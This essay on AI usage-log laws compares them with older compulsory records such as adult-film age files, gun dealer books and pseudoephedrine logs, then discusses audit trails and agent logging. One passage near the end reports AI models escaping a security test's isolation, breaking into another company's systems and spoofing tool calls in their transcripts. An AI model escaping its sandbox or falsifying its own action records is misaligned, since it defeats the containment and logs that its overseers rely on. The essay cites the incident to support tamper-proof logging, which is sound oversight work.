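# What Compulsory Producer Records Show About Mandatory AI Usage Logs

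## Three compulsory records and how they work

A compulsory record is one that the law requires a private business to make and keep so that officials can consult it later. In the United States, producers of sexually explicit films must record each performer's identity and age. Gun dealers must record every firearm they receive and sell, and pharmacies must record who buys certain cold medicines and who collects certain prescription drugs. The reasoning is much the same in each case: officials cannot watch every film shoot or transaction, so they get a right to inspect the business's records.

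Some lawmakers have also turned to compulsory records for artificial intelligence. Laws in force or under discussion require an AI provider (the company that develops an AI system or puts it on the market) or a deployer (an organisation that uses the system in its own work) to keep an AI usage log, which records people's requests to the system and what it did or produced in response. These requirements are too new to have much of a track record, but the older ones go back decades. What does experience with the older records suggest would happen if AI companies had to record what their systems generate?

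Four tests help to assess a record-keeping regime. Compliance is whether the businesses that must keep the record make complete and accurate entries, and whether officials notice when they do not. Avoidance is how easily the people the record is most meant to capture can stay off it. Privacy is how much the record reveals about everyone else on it, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Value as evidence is whether an entry helps officials to find someone or prove a case. A regime can do well on one test and badly on another, and much depends on who writes the entry, what they check beforehand, where the entry is kept and who may read it.

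### Age records for adult film

Since 1984 Congress has made it a crime to use children in sexually explicit material, whether or not anyone sells it. Circuit Judge Smith (2015), in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Attorney General United States of America*, recounted that producers kept using performers who looked young and that police had difficulty judging age by eye. One expert in that case, Francis Biro, put the margin of error at two to five years even for specialists in physical maturation. Congress therefore moved the burden of establishing age to producers. The Child Protection and Obscenity Enforcement Act of 1988 created 18 U.S.C. 2257 (Section 2257), which requires producers to document the age of every performer, including those who are plainly middle-aged.

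Before filming a performer, the producer must examine an official photo identity card and record the performer's legal name and date of birth. The producer must also record every other name the performer has ever used, including maiden and stage names, but can take the performer's word for these. The statute, in the part of the U.S. Code titled *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, sets out the basic duties. Justice Department regulations, in the part of the Code of Federal Regulations that begins *Child Protection Restoration and Penalties Enhancement Act of 1990* (2015), give the details. The producer must keep a legible copy of the identity card and, for anything filmed after June 2005, a copy of the depiction itself, with its web address if it is online. For a live stream, the file needs enough footage to identify the performer. An inspector can then compare the face on the card with the face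 on screen, which a written entry alone would not allow.

The producer then files the record alphabetically by legal name, with cross-references to every alias and every title in which the person appears. An inspector can start from a film and find its performers, or start from a performer and find all the films they made with that producer. The producer must keep these files separate from its other papers, so that an inspection does not extend to the company's accounts. It can store them on its business premises or pay an outside custodian to hold them. The retention period, which is how long a record must be kept, is seven years from the last addition, or five years after the business closes. Since each new title counts as an addition, the record of someone who works regularly for one producer may never expire.

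Every copy of the work must also carry a label with the street address where the records are kept, and a post office box is not allowed. On a website, the label or a link to it must appear on every page that shows such an image. A photographer who works from home and hires no custodian therefore has to publish a home address.

The regulations apply the record-keeping duty to primary producers, who film or photograph, and to secondary producers, who publish the result or manage the explicit content of a website. The duty does not cover companies that only distribute the material, host it without selecting it or provide internet access. A secondary producer may rely on copies of the primary producer's records, so copies of a performer's identity documents can end up with several companies the performer has never dealt with. Either producer may black out addresses and social security numbers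 in those copies, but not the identity card number. Any law that puts logging duties on both AI providers and deployers also has to settle who holds the full record and who holds a copy.

In 2006 Congress extended similar duties to simulated sex scenes through a companion provision, Section 2257A. A mainstream film or television studio that already collects its performers' names, addresses and birth dates for tax or employment purposes can certify this in a letter to the Attorney General instead of meeting the other requirements.

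Justice Department investigators may read and copy the files. The regulations let them arrive without notice during business hours, at most once every four months unless they have reasonable suspicion of a violation. These rules were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026, although Smith and his colleagues had held in 2015 that inspectors need a warrant. A use restriction, a rule that limits the purposes for which officials may use a compulsory record, allows prosecutors to use the files as evidence only in cases about child exploitation, obscenity or false information. However, an officer who comes across evidence of any felony during an inspection may seize it.

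Under the 1988 text, failing to keep records was not an offence. But if prosecutors charged a producer with using a minor and the producer had no record for the performer, the court was to presume that the performer was a minor unless the producer proved otherwise. In 1990 Congress dropped that presumption and made failing to keep records a crime. A producer who keeps no records, knowingly makes a false entry, knowingly leaves off the label or refuses an inspection now faces up to five years in prison, and between two and ten years for a repeat offence, even if every performer was an adult. Knowingly selling an unlabelled work is also an offence, but a seller need not check that the label is true.

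### The gun dealer's book and Form 4473

Firearms records start with the gun. Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, anyone in the business of selling guns needs a federal licence and must keep records in a form that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) prescribes. About 52,000 dealers and pawnbrokers held licences in the 2025 fiscal year, according to ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*.

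If a pistol reaches a shop from a wholesaler on a Monday, the dealer must enter it in the acquisition and disposition record, or dealer's book, by close of business on Tuesday. A dealer who holds an invoice with the same details has seven days. ATF's *Record of receipt and disposition* rule prescribes the columns: the date, the wholesaler's name and licence number, the manufacturer and any importer, the model, serial number, type and calibre. After a sale, the dealer has seven days to complete the right-hand side of the line with the date and the buyer's name and address, or the number of a separate form that contains them.

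An inspector can count the guns on the premises and compare them with the lines in the book that are still half blank. A half-blank line with no matching gun means that either the gun or an entry is missing. A Section 2257 inspector has no comparable stock to count, and neither would anyone checking an AI usage log, unless the provider kept an independent tally of what its system had produced.

The separate form is Form 4473, the Firearms Transaction Record, which a dealer must complete before handing a gun to an unlicensed buyer. The buyer certifies the answers and shows an identity document. The dealer records the document and the details of the gun, signs, and notes the contact with the National Instant Criminal Background Check System, the FBI service that checks whether the law bars the buyer from having a gun. The check determines whether the sale can go ahead, and the form preserves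 evidence that the dealer requested it. Dealers must also keep the forms for sales that fell through, in a separate file. Anyone drafting AI logging rules will likewise have to decide whether to require records of refused requests, which may interest an investigator more than answered ones.

Most of this record-keeping still uses bound books and paper forms, and electronic alternatives need ATF approval. In May 2026 ATF (2026) proposed a general authorisation for dealers to create and store their records electronically.

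How long the records should last has been in dispute for forty years. Dealers originally had to keep them until they went out of business. ATF cut the period to 20 years in 1985 and restored permanent retention in 2022. The permanent rule was still in force in June 2026, according to the *Record retention* page of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. In *Firearm Records Retention Periods*, a May 2026 proposal, ATF suggested 20 or 30 years instead. It argued that old records seldom help trace a recovered gun to its first buyer, since about 89 per cent of successful traces in fiscal 2024 relied on records less than 20 years old. Parsons (2026) objected in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, written for the gun-control group Everytown, that a small percentage still means a large number of guns. ATF's own table supports her, listing 49,920 traces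 that year through records more than 20 years old. The figures do not settle the dispute, because neither side counts how many of those traces solved a crime.

When a dealer closes for good, the books and forms go to ATF within 30 days. ATF converts them to images and had about 1.3 billion by June 2025. Because several federal provisions forbid a national registry of gun owners, ATF staff can search the archive by serial number but not by a person's name, as Parsons explains. An official can learn who first bought a particular pistol but cannot list the guns a particular person owns. The law limits how officials may search this record, whereas Section 2257 limits how its records may be used in court. Gun-rights groups still distrust the arrangement, and ATF cited their fears as one reason for proposing to destroy old images.

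### The pharmacy counter

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant that can be made into methamphetamine. According to the Federal Register's *Retail Sales of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006), Congress passed acts in 1996 and 2000 that capped how much shops could sell over the counter without keeping records, and generally exempted blister packs. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2006 then introduced the pseudoephedrine log, a register of buyers.

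The eCFR's *Retail Sale of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* requires shops to keep certain cold medicines behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, and customers to show photo identification. The log records the product, the quantity, the customer's name and address, and the date and time of the sale, and the customer signs it. If the customer writes the entry, the seller checks the name against the identification. If the seller types it, the customer confirms that it is correct. A printed warning beside the log gives the maximum penalty for an individual's false entry as five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The sale of a single package containing no more than 60 milligrams of pseudoephedrine needs no entry.

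The shop must keep each entry for at least two years, in the store or at one central office. Officers of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and state and local police may read the entries, but only to check compliance with federal food and drug law or to help with a product recall. A shop that hands over entries in good faith is immune from civil suits unless it acts with gross negligence or deliberate misconduct.

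A shop may not sell one person more than 3.6 grams in a day, and a buyer may not acquire more than 9 grams in 30 days. A pharmacist with a paper log can add up the sales in her own book, but she cannot see what the same customer bought at another shop. The National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx) links the shops' logs. The software developer Appriss Health built it, and the National Association of Drug Diversion Investigators, a nonprofit, offers it free to states and pharmacies, according to NADDI's *National Precursor Log Exchange [NPLEx]*. When the pharmacist enters a sale, the system totals that person's purchases across the linked shops and returns an alert to stop the sale if it would break a limit. According to the Washington State Department of Health, a retailer who reasonably fears imminent bodily harm may override the alert and sell.

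With that step, the log controls the sale itself as well as recording it. It also allows surveillance that a paper book could not. According to Equifax's *NPLEx* page, police can search the system for suspects, receive a near real-time notice when a person of interest buys or tries to buy, and watch sales at up to five chosen stores as they happen. Equifax, which now markets the service, says it covers 90 per cent of the country's transactions, based on 2024 data.

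The Consumer Healthcare Products Association, the trade body for the makers of these medicines, reported that 38 states require NPLEx and that the system blocked the sale of nearly 2 million boxes in 2024. The figures come from a statement applauding a Mississippi law that makes every manufacturer share the system's costs (CHPA, 2025). The number of blocked boxes doesn't show how much methamphetamine production the system prevented, because some of those customers presumably had a long cold and lost track of their purchases, and others could send a friend to buy for them. The Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, concluded in *Drug Control* (2013) that linked logs could enforce the limits but had not reduced the number of methamphetamine labs, largely because of smurfing, in which many people each buy a legal amount for the same cook.

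When a pharmacy fills a prescription for an opioid or other controlled drug, it reports the prescription to a state-run monitoring database. An entry typically shows the patient, prescriber, pharmacy, drug, quantity and date. Every state now has such a database. Missouri's statewide programme started in December 2023, long after most others, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards' *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* describes how each state decides which agency holds the data, which drugs are covered, and who may see the data and under what circumstances. The health department holds the data in Alabama, the pharmacy board in Alaska and the attorney general's office in California.

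Unlike the other records, these databases are consulted in the ordinary course of treatment, not only after something has gone wrong. A doctor can check a patient's history before writing a prescription, and a pharmacist can check it before filling one. This use took time to establish. PDMP TTAC's *PDMP Administrators Orientation Package* (2024), a guide from the federally supported training centre for these programmes, recounts that drug companies and practitioners' organisations fought the early databases, one of them as far as the Supreme Court. The centre's *PDMP Policies and Capabilities 2024 Assessment Results* reports that the emphasis has moved from enforcement towards patient care. Many patients will welcome the change, but it also shows that the purpose of a compulsory record can shift after people are already in it.

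### The records side by side

| | Section 2257 file | Dealer's book and Form 4473 | Pseudoephedrine log | Prescription monitoring database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-keeper | Film or image producer, including some publishers and websites | Licensed firearms business | Retail seller | Pharmacy or other dispenser, which reports to the state |
| Person recorded | Performer | Buyer, and the supplier of the gun | Buyer | Patient and prescriber |
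| Fields | Legal name, birth date, aliases, copy of identity card, copy of the depiction, titles | Gun's make, model and serial number, dates, supplier, buyer, identity document, background-check contact | Product, quantity, name, address, date, time, signature | Typically patient, prescriber, pharmacy, drug, quantity, date |
| Custodian | Producer or an outside custodian | Dealer, then ATF once the business closes | Shop or its central office; a linked system in NPLEx states | State agency |
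| Retention period | Seven years from the last addition; five after closure | Until the business closes, then indefinitely at ATF (20 or 30 years proposed) | At least two years | Varies by state |
| Reader | Justice Department investigators | ATF, for inspections and traces | DEA, state and local police | Prescribers, pharmacists and some officials |

All of these records cover acts that are fairly rare, physical and already regulated. Most people buy a gun or a box of decongestant a few times a year at most, and Equifax counts a little over 120,000 pseudoephedrine transactions a day across the NPLEx network. In each transaction, one person shows a card to another face to face. Generating text or images with an AI system involves no such meeting. One user can make dozens of requests in an afternoon, and a program can make thousands with nobody present. People may type a draft letter, a question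 about a rash or a half-formed political opinion, which has more in common with a diary or a private conversation than with a purchase.

How well experience with the older records applies to AI therefore depends on what a log contains. An event log, which holds only the time, the account and the model version, would resemble the pseudoephedrine log but be far longer. A content log, which also keeps the prompt and the output, has no counterpart in gun shop or pharmacy records. The closest match is the Section 2257 file, which includes a copy of the depiction, but the producer usually made that depiction in order to publish it. Experience with incomplete entries and inactive inspectors probably applies to AI quite well, but anyone judging from the older regimes is likely to underestimate the loss of privacy.

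The Section 2257 litigation offers a little evidence that identification requirements deter people. Two of the plaintiffs, Betty Dodson and Carlin Ross, ran an educational website that displayed anonymous photographs of genitals to show readers that their bodies were normal. Smith noted that submissions fell markedly after the two women began asking contributors for identification. One website with unusually shy contributors cannot show how a larger public would react to logging, but the request for identification was enough to keep those contributors away, even with no inspector involved.

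## The logs AI laws already require

Whether AI logging would discourage people in the same way depends on what companies must record, and the laws passed so far require less than one might expect. The European Union's logging duty is the broadest, but it lets companies decide most of what the log contains and does not yet apply. China, California and Utah have narrower duties, each tied to one kind of output or decision.

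### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to systems it classes as high-risk. According to a legal note on Mondaq, these include stand-alone systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, machinery and toys. For example, a program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but a chatbot that helps someone write a birthday speech is not.

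Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, and to the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring in use. For most systems, the article doesn't list which fields to record or mention prompts, outputs or the user's identity.

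The exception is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, such as by comparing faces on camera footage with a watchlist. For these systems, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. If a camera scans 10,000 faces at a railway station and flags two, the log must include those two images and the identities of the staff who checked them, but need not include the other 9,998. Gun dealers, by contrast, must keep the forms even for sales that fell through.

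Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 12 alone does not oblige anyone to keep a log. If a hospital runs a diagnostic system on its own servers, the hospital will normally hold the logs. If a recruitment agency uses a screening tool through the supplier's website, the supplier probably will. Because the duty under the Act depends on who controls the logs, a provider can largely decide who must keep them when it designs the product. Where relevant, the provider's instructions must explain how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

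This works less well when a third company is involved. Suppose the screening tool runs on a general model that its provider rents from a large AI developer. The developer may hold the most detailed record of the model's inputs and outputs, yet it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the tool. Article 25 requires the developer and the tool's provider to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, so access to those records may depend on how well they drafted the contract.

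Six months is short compared with the older records. A pharmacy must keep its pseudoephedrine log for two years, and a film producer must keep a performer's file for at least seven years unless the producer closes. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents that financial-services law already requires. Providers must keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, so an investigator may often be able to learn how a company designed a system but not what the system did on a particular day.

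Under Article 21, a provider must give a competent authority access to the logs under its control if the authority sends a reasoned request. By contrast, the regulations under Section 2257 allow Justice Department investigators to arrive unannounced. The authority must keep what it learns confidential. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it who can hand over the logs. Article 26 has no matching provision on deployers' logs, only a general duty to cooperate with the authorities.

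Police forces that use biometric identification on footage after the event must also document each use in the police file. On request, they must show this record, without sensitive operational data, to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and to the data-protection authority. They must report on their use once a year. In a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, they generally need permission from a judicial authority, or from an administrative one whose binding decisions a court can review. They can seek it up to 48 hours afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop that use and delete the personal data linked to it.

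### Later dates and unfinished standards

None of these logging duties applies yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In the recitals, which give the reasons for the law, the legislators wrote that late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

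Many systems will be exempt for longer, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. A company that begins selling a CV-screening tool in November 2027 and never substantially redesigns it could leave it without a compliant log indefinitely. If the tool is meant for public authorities, its provider and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Justice Department similarly limited its rule on keeping a copy of the depiction in performers' files to material filmed after June 2005, but old software, unlike an old film, continues to make decisions about people.

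The missing standards matter because Article 12 is so general. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. No logging standard has reached that point. *Two standards, one architecture* (Adam Leon Smith, 2026) describes two that are being drafted. ISO/IEC 24970, an international specification for AI logging, had just reached its final draft in June 2026. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and ties it to the Act, and had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment.

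*Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists a 2026 final draft of the European version of ISO/IEC 24970. The planned publication date for prEN 18229-1 is 30 May 2027, which would give companies about six months before the first high-risk duties begin and leave little room for delay. The standards programme is slow, but it has produced a related standard on quality management, EN 18286, which became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

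The drafts give some idea of what companies will log. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the European draft, treats almost any change of state as an event, including a new temperature reading, a device switching off, a drop in prediction accuracy and a change in security status. An expected change that fails to happen also counts. In this draft, traceability means being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to check that it still matched the version on the market and was operating within its intended purpose. ATF traces a gun to find a person, whereas the European log is mainly meant to trace a machine's behaviour, and who was using the machine may not matter.

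One provision in the draft could extend retention far beyond six months. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. With a system that helps read scans, a missed tumour might not come to light for years.

The international draft is also mostly about faults. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes entries for errors, failed operations, retries and recovery, along with time stamps and component identifiers. The list includes user IDs where privacy permits. The draft sets no fixed format and calls for long-term storage only where regulation or law requires the log. Under these drafts, most companies would keep an event log.

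### Unlabelled content in China

China's rules on labeling AI-generated content, in force since 1 September 2025, include a logging duty. The *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025; unofficial English translation in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws) require many AI services to put a visible or audible label on the text, images, audio and video they generate. Services must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content.

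Article 9 lets a provider supply output without the visible label to a user who asks for it, such as a designer who wants a clean image for a poster. The service agreement must make clear that the user is then responsible for labelling, and the provider must store the relevant logs for at least six months. A passer-by who sees the poster cannot tell that an AI system made the image, but the provider should be able to show from its logs who asked for it and accepted responsibility.

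Article 9 does not define "relevant". A narrow reading would cover the account, the time, the request for an unlabelled file and the user's acceptance of the terms. A broad reading would add the prompt and the image. The narrow reading seems enough for the article's purpose, provided the provider can connect the entry to a particular file. The hidden label could help, because Article 9 lifts only the requirement for a visible one. If the provider logs the content reference number next to the account, an investigator holding the file could find the user, much as a serial number can be used to find an entry in a dealer's book. The Measures don't describe that step, and the link fails if someone strips the metadata, although Article 10 forbids malicious removal of labels.

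The Measures also do not specify who may read the logs or under what procedure. Regulators for internet information, telecommunications, public security, television and radio handle violations under other laws. The duty to keep logs does not apply when a user accepts a visible label.

### Police reports and hiring decisions in California

California's record-keeping duty applies to the police. Some forces use software that drafts an officer's report from body-camera audio or video. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complained that a leading product, Axon's Draft One, did not save the text it generated. Once an officer had pasted the text into a report and closed the window, nobody could check which words came from the software and which came from the officer. A product manager at Axon had explained that this was deliberate, because stored drafts would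 create more disclosure work for police forces and prosecutors.

*California SB 524* (AGORA) has been in force since January 2026. If a law enforcement officer uses AI to produce any part of an official report, the agency must keep the first draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the report. The audit trail must identify the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage that went into the report. The report must name the AI program and disclose its use, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct.

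This is a narrow content log. It preserves the AI's first draft, which a defence lawyer could compare with the signed report to see what the officer changed, though the statute does not specify who may read the draft. It does not require the intermediate edits, the software's settings or the model version. The statute also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement, which presumably stops a lawyer from treating a software mistake as an earlier, contradictory account by the officer. Congress protected film producers similarly by limiting the use of their files as evidence.

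The statute applies to software that drafts reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. It probably doesn't cover an officer who types rough notes into a general chatbot and asks for a tidy report. The vendor may use the agency's information only for the agency's purposes or under a court order, although it may access the data to fix faults, reduce bias and improve the system. Those exceptions give the vendor quite a lot of room to use the data in developing its product.

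SB 524 also differs from the older compulsory records by requiring a public body to record its own conduct, and the person the record identifies is the officer. Film producers, gun dealers and pharmacies are private businesses that keep records for the state.

California employers must keep more kinds of records. Under state Civil Rights Council rules in force since October 2025, an employer that uses an automated system to help decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss must keep the related data for four years, including what went into the system about an applicant or employee and what came out. For a program that ranks job applications, that could mean keeping each application and its score. The purpose is to let someone who alleges discrimination test how the system treated people, which an event log of times and account numbers would not allow.

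### Consent to intimate images

Utah's HB 276 is the closest AI counterpart to Section 2257. The governor signed it on 24 March 2026, according to the Better Utah Institute's bill tracker, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, State of Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026), covers services that let users generate intimate images. Before generating a counterfeit intimate image of a recognisable person, a service must obtain that person's consent. It must confirm the identity of whoever gives consent "with reasonable accuracy" and keep a record of the consent for at least seven years.

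The seven years match the basic period for performers' files, but Utah requires less proof. Its law does not prescribe a document like the identity card that film producers must copy, and it forbids the service to demand more personal information than the service reasonably needs. The law also does not require a record of the user who requested the image.

Consent must also be specific to the image, given before the image is made, and open to withdrawal. A service therefore needs an entry for each image, and to show later which image a consent covered, it would need some way to identify that image. It could keep a copy, but it would then hold an archive of intimate pictures. The text requires neither a copy nor a hash, but a hash, which is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes, would be safer.

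People depicted without consent can sue, and the service's record is part of its defence. A service is not liable if, among other things, it had a published policy, a working consent system and reasonable safeguards, and acted promptly when it learned of a violation. This protection applies even if the service produced a non-consensual image, as long as it reasonably relied on the information in the consent system. Under the original Section 2257, a missing record likewise counted against a producer in court but was not a crime. The bill adds a companion act on labelling to the list of laws that Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces, but it does not add the consent rules, so the first outsider to read a consent record may well be a lawyer working on a lawsuit.

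A person can sue until ten years after the violation, or three years after discovering it if that is later. A service that deletes a record after the required seven years could therefore face a claim in the ninth year without the evidence it needs. Cautious services will probably keep the records longer than the law requires, as businesses often do when a record protects them.

Much of the industry can avoid the consent system. A service that reliably blocks all intimate images does not need one to qualify for the protection. The definition also excludes software that runs only on the user's own device, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used.

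Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned systems intended to generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that foreseeably produce them because they lack reasonable safeguards. Recital 12 of the 2026 regulation adds that a system intended for such images should come with a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A company can hardly demonstrate consent without a record of it. But the recital sets no retention period, and recitals do not bind on their own, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* points out.

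| Duty | Record-keeper | Contents | Minimum retention | Who may see it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider and deployer, each for logs it controls | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Six months | Competent authorities, by reasoned request to the provider | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | Provider and deployer, each for logs it controls | Times of use, database, matched input, people who verified the result | Six months | Competent authorities, by reasoned request to the provider | 2 December 2027 |
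| China, Article 9 | Provider | "Relevant logs" for output without a visible label | Six months | Not specified | 1 September 2025 |
| California SB 524 | Police agency | First AI draft, user, footage | As long as the report | Not specified | January 2026 |
| California employment rules | Employer | Data that went into or came out of automated decisions | Four years | State civil rights investigators | October 2025 |
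| Utah HB 276 | Service that generates intimate images | Consent of the person depicted | Seven years | Not specified; likely to emerge in lawsuits | 1 January 2027 |

### General chatbots and everyday conversations

None of these laws makes the provider of a general chatbot keep every conversation. Such a duty would most likely appear in laws on companion chatbots, because these chatbots hold continuing conversations with people who may be lonely, young or in distress. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve US state laws passed so far. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The common requirements are to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, protect minors, respond to signs of suicide or self-harm and, in several states, stop chatbots from posing as licensed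 professionals. They do not include a duty to keep conversations.

Some of these laws may still lead providers to keep records. All twelve require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts, which software can do as a message arrives, without storing it. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require an escalation procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. To recognize a repeated sign, a provider needs some record of the earlier one. A count attached to the account might be enough. Even that very small event log would be sensitive. It would hold none of the person's words, but it would show that an identifiable person had expressed suicidal thoughts several times. Colorado's attorney general proposed further rules in August 2026, which may affect how companies carry out the state's law.

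The Act's logging articles do not cover ordinary chatbots, and someone who uses a chatbot for purely personal purposes has no duties as a deployer. Most chatbots run on general-purpose models, which are broadly capable models with their own EU rules. According to the Mondaq note, those rules concern transparency, reporting and, for the largest models, systemic risk. Under Article 25, however, a company that gives a general system a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the logging duty. The original developer can avoid the duty to help that company by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

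Vague wording could lead providers to keep fuller logs than legislators intended. A provider unsure which events an EU authority will consider relevant may store its high-risk system's prompts and outputs to be safe, and a Chinese provider unsure what counts as "relevant logs" could do the same. Data-protection law, at least in Europe, gives providers a reason to store less. Even without a general logging duty, companies keep many conversations for their own purposes, and a court can order a company to keep more, as one did with OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2025.

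This comparison covers laws in the EU, China and several US states, and another country may already have gone further. Where these laws require content to be kept, lawmakers had a particular dispute in mind, such as a contested police report or a rejected job application. Requiring general providers to keep everyone's conversations in case one later mattered would be a much larger step, with no close precedent in the AI laws or the older records.

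## What an AI usage log would contain and cost

Even a fuller log might be incomplete, because a single request to an AI system often passes through two or three companies, and none of them sees all of it.

### One request, several companies

Suppose a customer asks the chatbot in her bank's app whether she can afford a $300,000 mortgage. The bank is the deployer. Its software adds standing instructions to her question, looks up her income and current interest rates, and sends the combined text to the AI provider whose model the bank rents. The model may output a request for a repayment calculation, which the bank's software runs before sending back the result. The provider then returns an answer, and the bank's filter checks it before the customer reads it.

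| Item | What the bank can record | What the AI provider can record |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The customer's name and login | The bank's account; the customer's name only if the bank sends it |
| Time | When she asked and when the answer appeared | When the request arrived and the answer left |
| Model version | The model it asked for | The exact version that ran |
| Settings | Those it chose | Those the bank chose, plus the provider's own defaults and safety filters |
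| Prompt | Her words, and separately the text the bank added | The combined text |
| Output | The answer she read, after the bank's filter | The answer the model produced |
| Tool calls | Calls the bank's software carried out, with results | The model's requests for those calls, and any tools the provider runs itself |
| What happened next | Her loan application or complaint | Usually nothing |

If she later complains about the advice, the bank can show who asked and what she read. It may not know which version of the model answered, because one model name can cover several dated versions. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal from the software company JFrog, has separate fields for the model requested and the model used, for this or a similar reason. In its sample log, a request for Claude Opus 4.8 went to a version dated 1 July 2026. The provider knows the version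 but may not be able to identify the customer within the bank's traffic.

The two halves are easy to join if both companies log the same request number, but the companies may not want to exchange raw logs. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) suggest that each company publish a signed pointer to its own entry, along with a few harmless details such as the model version and a hash. An auditor could then check that the entries belong together without reading either company's confidential material.

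Many businesses rent their models through a cloud host, which adds a third possible record-keeper. Microsoft does not let OpenAI see the prompts and outputs of customers who use OpenAI's models through its Foundry service. Amazon's AWS, by contrast, blocks requests to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unless the customer has agreed to share data with Anthropic. A logging law that applied only to model developers would capture the Fable 5 conversations on AWS but miss the OpenAI conversations on Foundry.

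### The history of the system

A record of the mortgage conversation would not explain why the chatbot gave bad advice. Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a bank's assistant recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. The bank needs to know which version was live that day, which instructions and settings it used, and who had approved it. Companies often have this information, but it is scattered across configuration files, software-release records and email threads.

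Their audit trail is a single sequence of entries. Each entry has a number, a time, the system and person or program responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. It also has space for details, two hashes and an optional signature. Training runs, tests, launches and settings changes produce entries automatically. Staff add entries, with their reasons and any conditions, when they approve a release or waive a safety requirement.

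These entries are few compared with customers' requests, and they need not contain anything a customer typed. They may be more useful than the conversations to an investigator who wants to know whether a company behaved responsibly. But the paper acknowledges that a sequence of events doesn't establish that one caused another. It presents a small open-source program to show that the trail is practical, and leaves open whether auditors would use the trail or companies would behave differently because of it.

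### Agents that take many steps

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. In Kainan and Hershman's example, a developer asks a coding agent to limit how often other programs can call a company's ordering service. The agent reads the company's guidelines, edits a file and reports back. Three sessions contribute to one finished code change.

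For each session, the log holds the prompt, the model's reasoning, every tool call with its result, and the reply. When one agent starts another, the new session's log can include the parent session's number. Without that number, an investigator could find the agent that deleted a file but not the person whose instruction started the work.

Agents also use other companies' services. OpenAI says that when an agent running on its systems sends data to an outside tool server, the server's operator decides how long to keep it. If an agent books a flight, the AI provider might have the request and the reply, while the travel company has the record of what it did with the passenger's details.

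An investigator also can't assume that an agent's own account of its actions is accurate. Kainan and Hershman recount an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped the isolation of a security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Kainan and Hershman would therefore keep the log and the signing key where the agent's tools cannot reach them, but they don't report on this arrangement in use.

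### How a hash chain reveals changes

A record-keeper facing a complaint may be tempted to edit its own log. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act does not mention tampering, but *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper-evident logs among the controls an assessor could check. Tamper-evident logs usually use a hash chain. Each entry stores the previous entry's hash, and the software computes the new entry's hash from that stored hash and the new entry's contents.

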